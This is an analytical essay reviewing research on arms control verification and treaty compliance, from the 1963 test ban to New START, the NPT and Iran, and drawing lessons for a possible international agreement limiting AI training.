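Nuclear missiles were once hard to distinguish from space rockets. In 1964, when the superpowers discussed a freeze, the Soviet Union used the same boosters and launch sites for both. The United States wanted to inspect both programmes, and Moscow refused. By the early 1970s space rockets had grown larger and missiles had moved into underground silos, and Washington stopped asking for inspections. Coe and Vaynman attribute the later agreements to better satellites, whereas Vaynman and Volpe attribute them to the growing difference between missiles and space rockets. The two explanations are hard to separate, since a satellite photograph of a silo helps identify missiles only if space rockets are not kept in silos too.

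Low distinguishability and high integration together produce what they call a "dead zone", in which states need intrusive inspection but cannot safely allow it. Germ weapons fall into this zone because the equipment and knowledge needed to make them are spread through ordinary industry. Anti-satellite weapons do too, and the superpowers negotiated over them three times between 1978 and 1989 without success. A spacecraft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also sabotage it. Soviet negotiators wanted the American space shuttle on the list of banned weapons, and the Americans could not find a way to prove that it was harmless. In 1984 the Reagan administration told Congress that inspection might solve the problem in principle but would reveal too much.

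Vaynman and Volpe examined 24 technologies over 29 periods. They coded 23 of the periods as strongly supporting the theory and none as contradicting it. This is weaker evidence than it appears, because they predict "modest" prospects when only one of the two obstacles is present, and both success and failure can fit that prediction. They count both the failed missile freeze of 1964 and the successful nuclear and chemical treaties as strong support.

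They expect AI to fall into the dead zone, because a system's military purpose would be visible only in its inner workings and because AI will be built into so many other military and commercial products. But their data exclude technologies that merely improve other weapons, which is much of what military AI does. They left these out partly because states gain little from limiting them, so the absence of treaties would not test the theory. Their prediction for AI therefore extends the theory to a kind of technology they did not test.

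It is also a prediction about AI systems rather than about the chips that train them. Daley places large training clusters somewhere between missiles and biotechnology, because they are big industrial installations but may do civilian and military work side by side. A limit on very large training runs, whatever their purpose, would remove the need to tell civilian work from military work. Coe and Vaynman discuss a similar option for the 1930s, when the powers could have made tanks and army trucks easier to detect by banning all motor vehicles, but their economies would have had to do without them. The civilian economy would lose less from a limit on training, but the loss could still be very large.

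For technologies in the dead zone, Vaynman and Volpe recommend rules on behaviour instead of possession, like the rule on signals and distances for uncrewed warships. But other states can respond to a breach only after the damage is done. That may be tolerable for a collision at sea but not for an AI that has escaped control.

### Do states need the threat of punishment?

The theories so far assume that a government weighs its interests and would cheat if it could gain by it. *On Compliance* (Chayes and Chayes, 1993) argues that this is a poor guide to how governments behave. It assumes instead that states generally tend to keep their treaties. The paper presents this as a useful assumption rather than a finding, because nobody can measure the overall rate of compliance.

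They give several reasons for the tendency. Governments do not have time to reassess every commitment, so officials follow the established rule, and anyone who proposes to break it has to persuade the rest. Governments also negotiate treaties over years and change their view of their own interests in the process. Finally, officials feel obliged to obey the law. If the Soviet Union had built a missile defence system when no treaty forbade it, the United States would have responded in a limited way, but building one in breach of the 1972 treaty on such systems would have provoked broad hostility.

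On this view, most breaches come from ambiguous wording, governments' lack of means to carry out what they promised, and social and economic changes beyond their control, rather than from a deliberate decision to cheat. The remedy is consultation, better ways of settling disputes, technical and financial help, and more transparency. Sanctions are costly, hard to organise and of doubtful effect.

Downs and colleagues accept that compliance is generally high and enforcement rare, but they reject the conclusion that enforcement is unimportant. They compare this reasoning to that of a school board member who counts mistakes at concerts. She finds that orchestras that rehearse less make no more mistakes than others and concludes that rehearsals are useless, without noticing that those orchestras have switched to easier music. States can likewise choose treaties that are easy to keep.

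They argue that the important feature of a treaty is its depth, meaning how far it makes states depart from what they would have done anyway. In their example, two countries charge each other tariffs of 100 percent, with a discount factor of 0.95. A treaty that cuts tariffs by 5 percent holds if each violation brings two periods of punishment. Deeper cuts need longer punishment, because the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefit of cooperation. Even permanent punishment cannot support a cut of more than about 37 percent.

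They have some good evidence from arms control. The SALT II agreement of 1979 allowed the two superpowers to increase their nuclear weapons by 50 to 70 percent, close to what both had planned. The Washington Naval Treaty, which they regard as the most ambitious arms agreement, also had the most compliance problems, and ambiguity can hardly explain a Japanese battleship 95 percent heavier than announced. Their best evidence from outside the military concerns oil tankers. For more than two decades, tankers discharged several times as much oil at sea as the law permitted. After 1978, compliance became almost perfect under new rules that required tankers to carry special ballast tanks. Ports could detain ships that broke the rules, at a cost to the operator of about $20,000 a day.

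The 1987 missile treaty is harder for them to explain, because it eliminated a whole class of weapons without formal penalties. They reply that agreements of this period reflect the collapse of the Soviet system. That explains the treaties of the early 1990s better than it explains one signed four years before the Soviet Union ended. Penalties may also work without being written into a treaty. Dai reads their evidence as showing that the expectation of punishment helped the superpowers keep some treaties that had no formal enforcement provisions.

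The Chayeses' own example of the missile defence treaty suggests the same thing. If a breach would have provoked hostility across the board, Moscow had reason to fear punishment, whether or not its officials also felt bound by law. Downs and colleagues seem to have the stronger case about agreements that require states to give up something valuable, while the managerial approach is more convincing about the disputes that arise even between states that want a treaty to work.

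An AI agreement would produce many unintended breaches. Governments might disagree in good faith about whether two linked computations count as one training run, or might lack the staff to supervise their own companies. On the Chayeses' theory, such cases would make up most breaches, and the treaty should set up a body to interpret it and let members update technical limits by vote. On the rival theory, states would readily keep promises to test their models or share information, but that record would be weak evidence that they would keep to a ceiling on training. The ceiling would need a punishment that matched the gain from breaking it. Clear definitions would help under either theory, because they would also make it harder for a state that broke the ceiling deliberately to claim it had misunderstood the rule.

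### Does arms control fail where states most need it?

Dodge and Hochberg took their idea that arms races are about politics from Colin Gray, who doubted that better treaty design could solve the problem. In *House of Cards* (1992), he argued that arms control fails where states most need it, because the hostility that would make limits valuable also prevents states from agreeing on limits that matter. In his view, if relations improve enough for a serious agreement, the danger has passed.

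Cold War history gives this argument considerable support. The superpowers signed shallow agreements while they were hostile and deep ones when the hostility was ending. Talks on intermediate-range missiles failed in the tense early 1980s but succeeded under Mikhail Gorbachev.

The best reply is that political relations cannot explain the whole pattern. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1987 to eliminate intermediate-range missiles, but between 1987 and 1989 they failed to agree on limits for anti-satellite weapons. The two technologies differed in how hard it was to check compliance without exposing secrets. Between the world wars, the same rivals likewise limited battleships but not aircraft. Coe and Vaynman add that with good enough monitoring, an agreement does not depend on trust or peaceful intentions, since even enemies would rather have the same balance of power for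 less money. This reply shows that hostility alone does not rule out arms control, but not that hostile states can agree on deep cuts, of which there are few examples.

Applied to AI, Gray's argument implies that the United States and China will agree on minor precautions and keep racing for whatever they think could decide a conflict. Daley's forecast is more conditional. He thinks mutual monitoring is most plausible when neither side can be certain that a lead would last, because each then has reason to want early warning of the other's progress. Gray's argument applies much less to the danger of losing control of AI, because that danger would remain even if the two countries settled their quarrels.

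## Studies that compare many treaties

Coe and Vaynman argue that inspectors learn too much. If so, treaties that admit inspectors should be uncommon, and they are. *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI*, by Wan, Tefera and colleagues, sorts the 128 agreements in Uppsala University's arms control database, which run from 1817 to 2021, by how much oversight each one provides. Nearly 40 percent of them provide no oversight.

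### Oversight in 128 agreements

The analysis uses four levels:

- **Verified compliance:** an independent body, such as the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), has a right of access and can confirm what states report.
- **Demonstrated compliance:** states report on themselves and nobody checks.
- **Consultation:** members can raise concerns, but no binding procedure follows.
- **No oversight:** the agreement contains none of these. This is the largest group.

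The trend over time is just as discouraging. States concluded 17 new agreements with independent verification in the 1990s, none in the 2000s and two in the 2010s. One of those two, the New START treaty on American and Russian nuclear weapons, expired in February 2026 without a successor.

These figures come from a research sprint in April 2026, where about 60 professionals, students and early-career researchers worked with the data for two days. That is very little time to classify two centuries of treaties, and some of the results depend on how the team defined its categories.

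The team's definition requires inspectors to be independent. Yet the team's list of achievements from the great age of inspection includes the SALT agreements, which the superpowers checked through their own intelligence, according to Lamberth and Scharre. The list also includes START, the 1991 treaty on long-range nuclear weapons. Under START and New START, each country sent its own inspectors to the other's sites, and a joint commission of the two governments settled disputes by consensus, according to *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024). That may be the most useful model for the United States and China, but it involved no independent body. A strict reading of the definition would exclude both SALT and START from the count.

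The zero for the 2000s is also doubtful. In 2006 five Central Asian states signed a treaty that made their region a nuclear-weapon-free zone and required them to accept IAEA safeguards, the agency's system of inspections and accounting for nuclear material. This appears to be a new agreement with independent verification. A coder could reasonably exclude it because the safeguards system already existed. But South-East Asian and African states created similar zones in 1995 and 1996, and if the 17 agreements counted for the 1990s include those two, they would have to be excluded as well. Counting the Central Asian treaty would raise the 2000s figure only to one, so the steep fall after the 1990s would remain either way.

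A fall in new treaties also does not imply a fall in inspections. Inspections under START continued until 2009, and inspectors still work under the Chemical Weapons Convention, which has 193 members. Once nearly every country has joined such a treaty, countries have little reason to sign another on the same weapon.

Most importantly, the count records what agreements provide for, not whether states kept them. Wan and colleagues write that nothing slows the collapse of treaties without enforcement mechanisms. But the 1987 missile treaty and New START both had inspectors, and both have ended. The 1995 ban on permanently blinding lasers has no inspectors, and Scharre and Lamberth judge that it has worked "remarkably well to date".

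Another paper from the sprint, Uppsala University's *Trust but Quantify*, tries to measure the strength of verification by scoring 31 agreements on six features, including how deep inspectors' access goes, how independent they are and whether set events trigger an inspection automatically. The ranking depends on how users weight each feature, so there is no single correct order. The team reports that more dangerous weapons tend to have closer checks. Uppsala University (2026) suggests that governments could copy reporting duties and automatic triggers for frontier models, but that deep access to systems and training data would be much harder to arrange or justify.

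### Whether treaties change what states do

A 2022 paper in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* by Steven Hoffman, Mathieu Poirier and colleagues reviews 224 studies of treaties' effects. It includes a meta-analysis, which puts the results of the 82 better studies on a common scale and pools them. Poirier and Hoffman's *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work* summarises the findings for policymakers. Treaties on trade and finance consistently had their intended effects. Treaties on the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, maritime matters and security had no measurable effect, or there were too few rigorous studies to show one.

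They also compared four features that negotiators can write into a treaty: complaint procedures, oversight, transparency and enforcement. Enforcement here means penalties such as financial sanctions or expulsion from a treaty's governing body. Outside trade and finance, only enforcement was associated with better results. They conclude that future treaties outside those two fields are unlikely to be worth the effort without enforcement.

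This result rests on little evidence, none of it about arms, though it looks very important for anyone designing an AI agreement. According to Yun's news report on the synthesis, *Most international treaties are ineffective, Canadian study finds*, two of the five environmental treaties had enforcement mechanisms, as did nine of the 20 on trade and finance, but none of the 28 on human rights, humanitarian crises, maritime matters and security did. The advice to put penalties into security treaties therefore extrapolates from two environmental treaties.

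Hoffman and colleagues also included only treaties with more than two countries. This excludes SALT, START, New START and the 1987 missile treaty, the agreements most like a deal between the United States and China. Arms were never the project's main interest. Its published plan, *International law's effects on health and its social determinants*, lists environment, finance, health, human rights, humanitarianism and trade as examples of the fields to compare, but not security.

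The finding that oversight makes no difference seems to contradict Wasil and colleagues, who conclude from five case studies that verification is essential. They contrast the nuclear and chemical inspectorates with the ban on biological weapons, which has no inspectors and which the Soviet Union secretly broke for years. Neither conclusion is secure, because the synthesis contains few arms treaties and five cases are too few to separate the effect of inspection from other differences between nuclear and biological technology. By Wasil and colleagues' own account, an Iranian opposition group exposed Iran's secret nuclear programme in 2002, and the inspectors came afterwards.

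Treaties seemed to have smaller effects when more countries negotiated them, perhaps because a text that has to satisfy everyone becomes weaker. That favours starting AI negotiations with a small group. Effects were also larger when researchers measured them from the date of signature than from ratification or entry into force. Poirier and Hoffman take this as a sign that negotiating changes governments' attitudes, but it could equally mean that governments sign when they have already decided to change policy.

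### Why a useless treaty can look effective

That second possibility is an example of the selection problem. States choose which treaties to join, and those that join differ from those that stay out.

A treaty can look effective even if it changes no country's behavior. Suppose 90 of 100 countries never wanted a certain weapon, and all 90 sign a treaty banning it. The other ten want the weapon and refuse to sign, and five of them build it. Half of the non-members now have the weapon and none of the members do, but only the same five countries would have built it without the treaty. Crediting the treaty for this difference would be similar to the mistake that the school board member in Downs and colleagues' example made about orchestras.

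Researchers have done more to solve this problem for the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), under which all but five members promise not to acquire nuclear weapons, than for any other arms agreement. *Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons?*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, notes that no country has produced nuclear weapons while subject to the treaty and its safeguards. But India, Israel and Pakistan, which did produce them, never joined.

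The bias can also make a treaty look less effective than it is. CSIS's *Statistically Identifying the NPT's Effect on Nuclear Proliferation* describes a country that plans to build a bomb but joins the treaty under pressure from its allies, or to obtain civilian nuclear technology, and is then held back by inspections and the threat of sanctions. In another country, a new leader with nuclear ambitions inherits the treaty from an earlier government, and leaving would alert other countries. The treaty restrains both countries, but if either still makes some attempt at a weapon, a simple comparison will count that against the treaty. Researchers cannot tell these countries from the ones that never wanted a bomb, because all of them have reason to say they never did.

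Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu's *Do Arms Control Treaties Work?* (2016) used a three-step method to test whether the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty reduces proliferation. It listed 13 earlier statistical studies, of which six had linked the treaty to less proliferation and seven had found mixed results or no significant relationship.

1. They used what is known about each country in each year to estimate how likely it was to ratify the treaty.
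2. They paired a country that was a member in a given year with a very similar case, one about as likely to have ratified, that was not a member.
3. They compared how often each group pursued or acquired nuclear weapons.

In the example of the 100 countries, this method would compare members with non-members that looked equally interested in the weapon. If no country with that level of interest had signed, there would be no members to compare with the non-members.

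Fuhrmann and Lupu estimated that a country outside the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty had a 6.65 percent chance of pursuing nuclear weapons in a given year, compared with 1.14 percent for a member. This is the best statistical evidence that an arms treaty has restrained its members. But matching members with similar non-members accounts only for differences that researchers can observe, and a government that secretly wants a bomb hides the signs. Fuhrmann and Lupu acknowledge this and calculate that hidden differences would have to be quite large to reverse the result, which is reassuring but does not rule such differences out. Few countries have ever tried to build a bomb, and historians disagree about when some programmes began and ended, so reclassifying a handful of cases can change the findings of studies like this one.

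The NPT result probably also overstates how well an AI treaty could restrain a leading power. The NPT allows the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France to keep their nuclear weapons, so the study is mainly about whether other countries refrain from acquiring them. A limit on AI training would have to restrain the countries that are already ahead in AI.

### Scharre and Lamberth's criteria

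Statistical studies need many similar cases. Scharre and Lamberth instead compared varied attempts at arms control, from ancient prohibitions to modern treaties, and asked why some restrained states and others did not. They count an attempt as successful if it changed what states developed, built, deployed or used, even if some states broke it or it eventually collapsed.

Scharre and Lamberth built on two earlier lists. The legal scholar Sean Watts had proposed six factors that make a weapon easier or harder to regulate, and Rebecca Crootof had proposed eight that affect whether a ban succeeds. Both scholars considered the weapon's effectiveness most important. Scharre and Lamberth agree, and they divide the causes of success into desirability (whether states want the restraint) and feasibility (whether they can make it work).

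Lamberth and Scharre's best illustration of desirability is the contrast between nuclear and chemical weapons. Nuclear weapons cause far more suffering, but states have found it much easier to renounce chemical ones, which are less useful to them. Reciprocity matters as well. Lamberth and Scharre cite James Morrow's study of violations of the laws of war in 48 wars between states from 1900 to 1991. When one side broke a rule, the other almost always did the same. Democracies were somewhat slower to abandon a treaty, but Morrow concluded that "unilateral restraint is rare".

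Restraint may not be feasible even when both sides want it. Early in the Second World War, Britain and Germany each avoided bombing the other's cities. In August 1940, German aircraft went off course and bombed central London by mistake. Britain bombed Berlin in return, and Hitler then ordered the Blitz, ending the restraint. A military AI system that misidentified a target could cause the same kind of escalation, probably faster.

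The table applies their criteria to a rule that a human being must take every decision to launch a nuclear weapon.

| Criterion | Arms control is more likely when | The nuclear launch rule |
|---|---|---|
| Military value | The weapon gives no unique or decisive advantage | Mostly favourable: automation adds little except retaliation after leaders are dead |
| Horribleness | The weapon is inhumane, indiscriminate or destabilising | Favourable: a software error could start a nuclear war |
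| Reciprocity | Each side fears that the other will respond in kind | Weak: the other side may never learn of a breach |
| Clarity | Everyone knows where the line is | Mixed |
| Ability to comply | States can keep the rule under wartime conditions | Favourable: governments control their launch systems closely |
| Ability to verify | Others can see whether a state complies | Unfavourable |
| Number of countries | Few have to agree | Favourable: nine have nuclear weapons |

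The rule is less clear than it seems. If a computer reports an incoming attack and recommends a launch, and an officer has three minutes to approve it, the officer makes the decision in only a limited sense. Governments might well follow the rule anyway, even though rivals could not check whether they did. In terms of the repeated prisoner's dilemma, the gain from cheating is small, because a government that automates its launch decisions endangers its own people as well as everyone else's.

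This judgment about the rule does not follow from the criteria, though. Scharre and Lamberth put military value first but give no other weights, so two people could fill in the same table and reach opposite conclusions. For example, few countries would have to agree to a ceiling on training runs, and data centres are hard to hide, but if AI promises a decisive military advantage, then military value, the most important criterion, counts against the ceiling.

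Another weakness is the reliance on hindsight. Historians can judge the military value of poison gas because armies have used it, but nobody yet knows how much military advantage the next generation of AI models will bring. Governments will probably assume the worst about what a rival could do with those models.

### What the counts can tell negotiators about AI

A count of treaties gives a useful base rate for how often states accept independent inspectors. They have seldom done so, and hardly at all since the 1990s, so negotiators who propose an AI treaty with such inspectors have reason to expect slow progress and to prepare a version that works without them. The count does not show that inspecting AI is impossible, because political conditions also changed after the 1990s, and a count cannot separate their effect from the difficulty of inspection itself.

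Every agreement also has equal weight, so the 1817 agreement that limited British and American warships on the Great Lakes counts as much as the NPT. For AI, two or three agreements could matter more than the other hundred combined.

The Uppsala count omits agreements that states never signed. If governments sign only what they expect to keep, a list of signed treaties will make arms control look easier than it is. Kreps's *The Institutional Design of Arms Control Agreements* compiles a dataset of every arms control agreement proposed since 1945, with dates of signature and entry into force where these exist. This dataset could show which kinds of proposal fail, which is useful for AI because most ideas for AI rules are still proposals.

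The selection problem would be especially severe for a ceiling on training, because only a few countries have companies that could exceed a high ceiling. If 150 countries ratified the treaty and all but the United States and China complied, the compliance rate would be almost 99 percent, but the treaty would have failed completely. A negotiator should ignore the overall compliance rate and ask what each of the few capable countries would do without the treaty.

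In another analysis of the same 128 agreements, published in June, Uppsala University (2026) concludes that domestic politics is the binding constraint, and that the data cannot show who will do the slow and costly work of turning promises into domestic rules. CSIS likewise suggests studying individual countries in depth to find out whether their leaders wanted the weapon and what stopped them. Treaty texts hold little information about this. The evidence is in archives, memoirs and inspection records, and it exists for only a small number of treaties.

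## Treaties with inspectors: nuclear and chemical weapons

Foreign or international inspectors have looked for cheating under a handful of nuclear and chemical weapons treaties. The records show fairly well how long detection took and what other governments did next. The earliest case, however, is a treaty that ended up without inspectors because two governments could not agree on how many inspections to allow.

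### The 1963 test ban and "adequate" verification

In early 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, offered to admit inspectors three times a year, and the United States asked for seven visits. The inspectors would have looked for secret underground explosions, because seismograph readings could not always distinguish one from an earthquake. Each visit would also have been a chance to spy. As Daley notes, neither number came from a technical expert. The two sides also disagreed about procedures and wording, and they never reached an agreement on inspections. The treaty they signed with Britain that summer banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but not the underground tests that required inspectors.

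Both superpowers went on testing underground for more than 25 years. The treaty is still in force, and *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) finds no clear breach of it. The closest case is the Vela incident of 1979, when an American satellite recorded a double flash that may have been a member's nuclear test. The record is good partly because members promised only what others could check from a distance.

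Daley draws on the political scientist Nancy Gallagher's history of the politics of nuclear verification for the point that instruments cannot determine what counts as "adequate" verification. Scientists can work out how small an explosion a seismograph will detect and how often it will give a false alarm, but a government has to decide how much of the remaining risk to accept.

Suppose that seismographs record ten suspicious events in a year, and that three of them are secret tests. If inspectors visit three of the ten sites at random, they have a 71 percent chance of finding at least one test. If they visit seven, the chance is 99 percent. Seismology can't settle whether 71 percent is enough, because that depends on how much harm three secret tests would do and how much a 71 percent risk of exposure would worry the government conducting them.

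Opponents of a treaty can also exploit uncertainty about whether cheating would be detected. A country can muffle a nuclear explosion by setting it off in a large underground cavity, but the usefulness of this technique depends on the rock, the construction work and the other traces that a cheat would leave. Opponents of a full test ban made the assumptions most favourable to a cheat and treated any remaining chance of a hidden test as a reason to reject the ban. Supporters stressed the difficulty of hiding a test and the consequences of being caught. Daley expects the same dispute over a limit on AI training, including "killer amendments masquerading as engineering requirements". That seems likely, although some of the objections will concern real gaps, and outsiders may find it hard to tell which ones.

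Joint technical work can narrow these arguments before negotiators take fixed positions. In 1976 the disarmament conference in Geneva set up the Group of Scientific Experts, which brought together seismologists from both Cold War blocs and neutral countries. Over two decades they designed a worldwide monitoring network and tested it in three rounds of data exchange. Negotiators later used many of their ideas in the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996.

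The network now has about 300 stations, which detect waves in the ground, the sea and the air and sample the air for radioactive particles. According to Baker, the network detected all six of North Korea's known tests. But the treaty is not in force, because 44 named countries must ratify it first. Baker counted eight that had not, and Russia withdrew its ratification in late 2023. Members cannot demand the on-site inspections the treaty provides for until it takes effect, and each inspection would then need the votes of 30 of the 51 members of the treaty's executive council.

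The US Senate rejected the treaty in 1999, after opponents argued, among other things, that very small tests could escape detection. Twenty years of shared science had reduced the uncertainty, but senators could still decide that it was too large. Daley thinks an AI agreement cannot wait twenty years. He suggests short rounds of joint testing by laboratories, chip makers and government agencies, which could begin unofficially.

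### The INF Treaty and the 9M729 missile

The 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. By June 1991 the two countries had destroyed 2,692 missiles, about two-thirds of them Soviet.

Each government listed where its missiles were, and the other sent inspectors at short notice to check the list, on a quota that began at 20 visits a year and later fell to 10. In each country, about 30 foreign monitors lived and worked year-round outside one missile plant. They did not enter the plant, but they could measure, weigh or X-ray anything leaving it that was large enough to hold a banned missile. The complete ban made inspection easier because a single missile was proof of a breach. It also helped satellite and radar monitoring, since a country that wanted to improve a banned missile would have to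 test it at a banned range.

The inspections ended in 2001, as the treaty provided. In 2014 the United States publicly accused Russia of testing a banned cruise missile, which it later identified as the 9M729. American officials said Russia had disguised the tests. The treaty let a country test a sea- or air-launched missile from a fixed launcher on land, and Russia fired the 9M729 from one to well over 500 kilometres. It also fired the missile from a mobile launcher, but to less than 500 kilometres. Each test looked lawful by itself, but together they let Russia develop a mobile missile with a forbidden range.

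The officials dated the first tests to the late 2000s, roughly five years before the public accusation. It is unclear how much of that time the United States took to notice the breach and how much it took to decide what to do. Baker tentatively concludes that American monitoring was adequate.

The response was much less so. Washington complained for five years while Russia went from testing the missile to deploying it. Moscow said that the missile could fly only 480 kilometres and displayed its launch canister in January 2019, which proved little because nobody can tell a missile's range by looking at it. Russia also complained that American missile-defence launchers in Romania could fire banned cruise missiles. The United States gave notice of withdrawal in February 2019, left the treaty in August and tested a missile of a banned range the same month. The withdrawal released Russia from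 the ban too, and it was only partly a punishment, because officials in Washington also disliked a treaty that left China free to build such missiles.

### New START

New START, which took effect in 2011, limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed nuclear warheads each, on no more than 700 deployed long-range missiles and bombers. Each country could inspect the other up to 18 times a year. Together they carried out 328 inspections and exchanged more than 25,000 notices about where their weapons were.

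During an inspection, the host declared how many warheads each missile at the base carried, and the visitors chose one missile to check. The host then uncovered its front section so that they could count the warheads, which had soft covers to hide their design. Baker explains that such detailed declarations are useful even if a government lies, because they make the lie easier to expose. An American inspector would need to know about many bases to disprove Russia's total number of missiles, but if Russia reported a number for every base, a visit to one base could expose the lie.

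The treaty broke down openly, and neither government accused the other of secretly exceeding the limits by a large amount. Inspections stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic, and in August 2022 Russia refused to resume them. According to Wasil and colleagues, the United States formally reported Russia's non-compliance in January 2023, and Russia suspended its participation the next month, giving Western support for Ukraine as its main reason. The United States responded by withholding data of its own and revoking the Russian inspectors' visas. Both governments said they would stay within the numerical limits.

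The treaty expired in February 2026. Vladimir Putin had offered to keep to the limits for another year if the United States did the same. Donald Trump let the treaty lapse and called for a better one. Russia's foreign minister then said Moscow would respect the old limits as long as Washington did. Neither country now has a legal duty to keep to those limits or any right to inspect the other.

Russia's violation was detected immediately, because a state cannot turn inspectors away in secret. The United States could punish Russia only by withholding information that it was itself required to share, which left both countries knowing less. An AI agreement between the United States and China would face the same danger, since a crisis over Taiwan could end the inspections even if both governments were still keeping to the limits.

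### What nuclear inspectors missed in Iraq

The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which took effect in 1970, covers far more countries, and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects the members without nuclear weapons.

The basic system works like a bank audit. Each state reports how much uranium and plutonium it has and where. Inspectors weigh and sample the material, seal containers, install cameras, and check whether the state's report is accurate. They visit every one, three or twelve months, depending on how quickly the state could turn the material into a bomb. For the most sensitive material, the agency aims for at least a 90 percent chance of noticing if enough for one weapon goes missing. According to Baker, the whole verification effort cost about $150 million in 2022, and no state has tried to divert a bomb's worth of material from a facility under these safeguards.

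States seeking a bomb built secret facilities instead. Baker cites a count of seven countries that pursued nuclear weapons while they were treaty members barred from having them: Iran, Iraq, Libya, North Korea, South Korea, Syria and Yugoslavia.

Iraq came closest to succeeding unnoticed. Its secret programme ran for about a decade, partly in buildings next to the ones that inspectors were visiting. Other governments learned its true extent only after Iraq's defeat in the 1991 Gulf War. The inspectors had checked the declared sites, which was all their agreement required. Baker reports several explanations for this limit. The negotiators expected intelligence agencies to find any secret plants, thought that few countries could build them, and considered wider access politically impossible.

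The discovery of Iraq's secret nuclear weapons program made stronger inspections possible. The agency began to use powers it already had, such as swabbing surfaces for traces of nuclear material. In 1997 it adopted a model for a further agreement, the Additional Protocol. A state that accepts the protocol must also declare sites that hold no nuclear material, such as factories that make centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium. Inspectors can visit on 24 hours' notice and ask to take samples almost anywhere in the country.

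The protocol is voluntary, and 144 states had one in force by June 2025, according to the IAEA. Even with these powers, proving that a country has no secret plant takes a long time. Of the 137 states with both agreements in force in 2024, the IAEA could conclude for only 75 that all their nuclear material was in peaceful use. For 61 others it could confirm this only for declared material, because it was still evaluating whether they had undeclared material, which does not mean they were cheating.

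Baker finds no known major failure of the stronger system, and counts Iran as the only country known to have pursued a weapon while applying it. That record is encouraging, but the selection problem described earlier applies here too. A government planning a secret programme has strong reason to reject the protocol, so few determined cheats have tested the system. Inspectors also still depend on national intelligence agencies for tips about where to look, which Baker considers irreplaceable.

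### North Korea and the withdrawal clause

North Korea accepted safeguards in 1992, and the first inspections showed that it had separated more plutonium than it had declared. The International Atomic Energy Agency asked to see two sites where it suspected the country had hidden nuclear waste. North Korea refused, and in March 1993 it announced that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

In 1993 North Korea announced that it would leave the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, but it suspended this decision a day before it would have taken effect. A 1994 deal with the United States froze North Korea's plutonium production in return for fuel oil and the promise of two power reactors. The deal collapsed in 2002, when the United States accused North Korea of enriching uranium in secret. North Korea expelled the inspectors and left the treaty in January 2003. The treaty requires three months'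 notice, but North Korea said it had already served all but one day of that in 1993. It tested a bomb in October 2006.

Fourteen years passed between the first inspections in North Korea and its first nuclear test, so other governments had ample warning, but they lacked a response that would work. China opposed sanctions in the Security Council, which in 1993 only called on North Korea to comply. The Clinton administration considered bombing the reactor in 1994 but feared a war that would devastate South Korea. The Council imposed serious sanctions only after the 2006 test, and North Korea has kept its weapons.

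The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty's withdrawal clause let North Korea keep what it had built and learned as a member. An AI treaty would have the same weakness if a state could collect chips for permitted work, give notice of withdrawal, and then use them for a training run the treaty prohibits.

### Iran, and sanctions that a veto could not stop

Iran has faced nearly every response listed in the first section, from complaint to force. After an opposition group exposed Iran's secret enrichment work in 2002, inspectors confirmed that Iran had breached its agreement. In 2006 the agency's governing board reported Iran to the Security Council, which ordered it to stop enriching uranium and imposed several rounds of sanctions.

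In 2015 Iran agreed with six powers, including the United States, to limit enrichment and give inspectors wider access in return for relief from sanctions. If one of the parties complained of a serious breach, the earlier UN sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Security Council voted to keep them suspended. Any permanent member could veto that vote and so restore the sanctions, and the other members could not veto their return.

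The United States left the deal in 2018. Iran was still keeping to its limits, according to the agency's reports, although documents that Israel had seized from an Iranian archive showed that Iran had hidden past weapons work. After the United States restored its sanctions, Iran openly exceeded the limits in stages, and in February 2021 it also stopped applying the Additional Protocol. The inspections were the most thorough that any country had accepted, but they covered only Iran's conduct and could not keep the United States in the deal.

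Britain, France and Germany used the special procedure in August 2025, and the UN sanctions returned in late September. Russia and China said the move had no legal force. The procedure prevented a veto, but sanctions do little if large trading partners refuse to apply them. It is still worth copying, although the United States and China would have to agree in advance to let others use it against them.

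By then force had overtaken diplomacy. Most of the dates below come from the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026), a report to the agency's board.

- 12 June 2025: The board found that Iran was breaking its safeguards agreement by failing to cooperate over undeclared nuclear material.
- 13 June 2025: Israel began bombing Iran, including its nuclear sites. The United States struck three of them on 22 June, and the agency withdrew its inspectors for safety by the end of the month.
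- 2 July 2025: Iran's president signed a law suspending cooperation with the agency.
- 9 September 2025: Iran and the agency agreed in Cairo on procedures for resuming inspections. Iran ended the agreement on 20 November, the day the board adopted another resolution on its conduct.
- 28 February 2026: The United States and Israel attacked again, and some nuclear sites were among the targets.
- 9 September 2026: The board voted 23 to 3 to report Iran to the Security Council. Russia and China voted against, so the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026) considers action by the Council unlikely.

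### Did bombing enforce the rule or damage inspection?

The bombing clearly reduced Iran's nuclear capability. Murphy (2026) writes in the Reuters report *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* that the strikes destroyed or badly damaged the three enrichment plants known to have been operating. Nearly 20 years of resolutions and sanctions had not done that.

It also left the inspectors unable to account for the most dangerous material. The agency estimates that when the bombing began, Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 percent, a short step from the 90 percent used in weapons. Inspectors had verified all but 8 kilograms of it. The Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026) cites the agency's head, Rafael Grossi, as saying that the stockpile would be enough for as many as ten bombs if Iran enriched it further. Inspectors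 should check such material every month. The Arms Control Association's *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran* reports that by November 2026 they had not seen it for 17 months, and that it probably survived the June 2025 strikes. In early 2026 satellite images showed vehicles moving regularly around the entrance to the tunnels at Isfahan where Iran had stored some of it.

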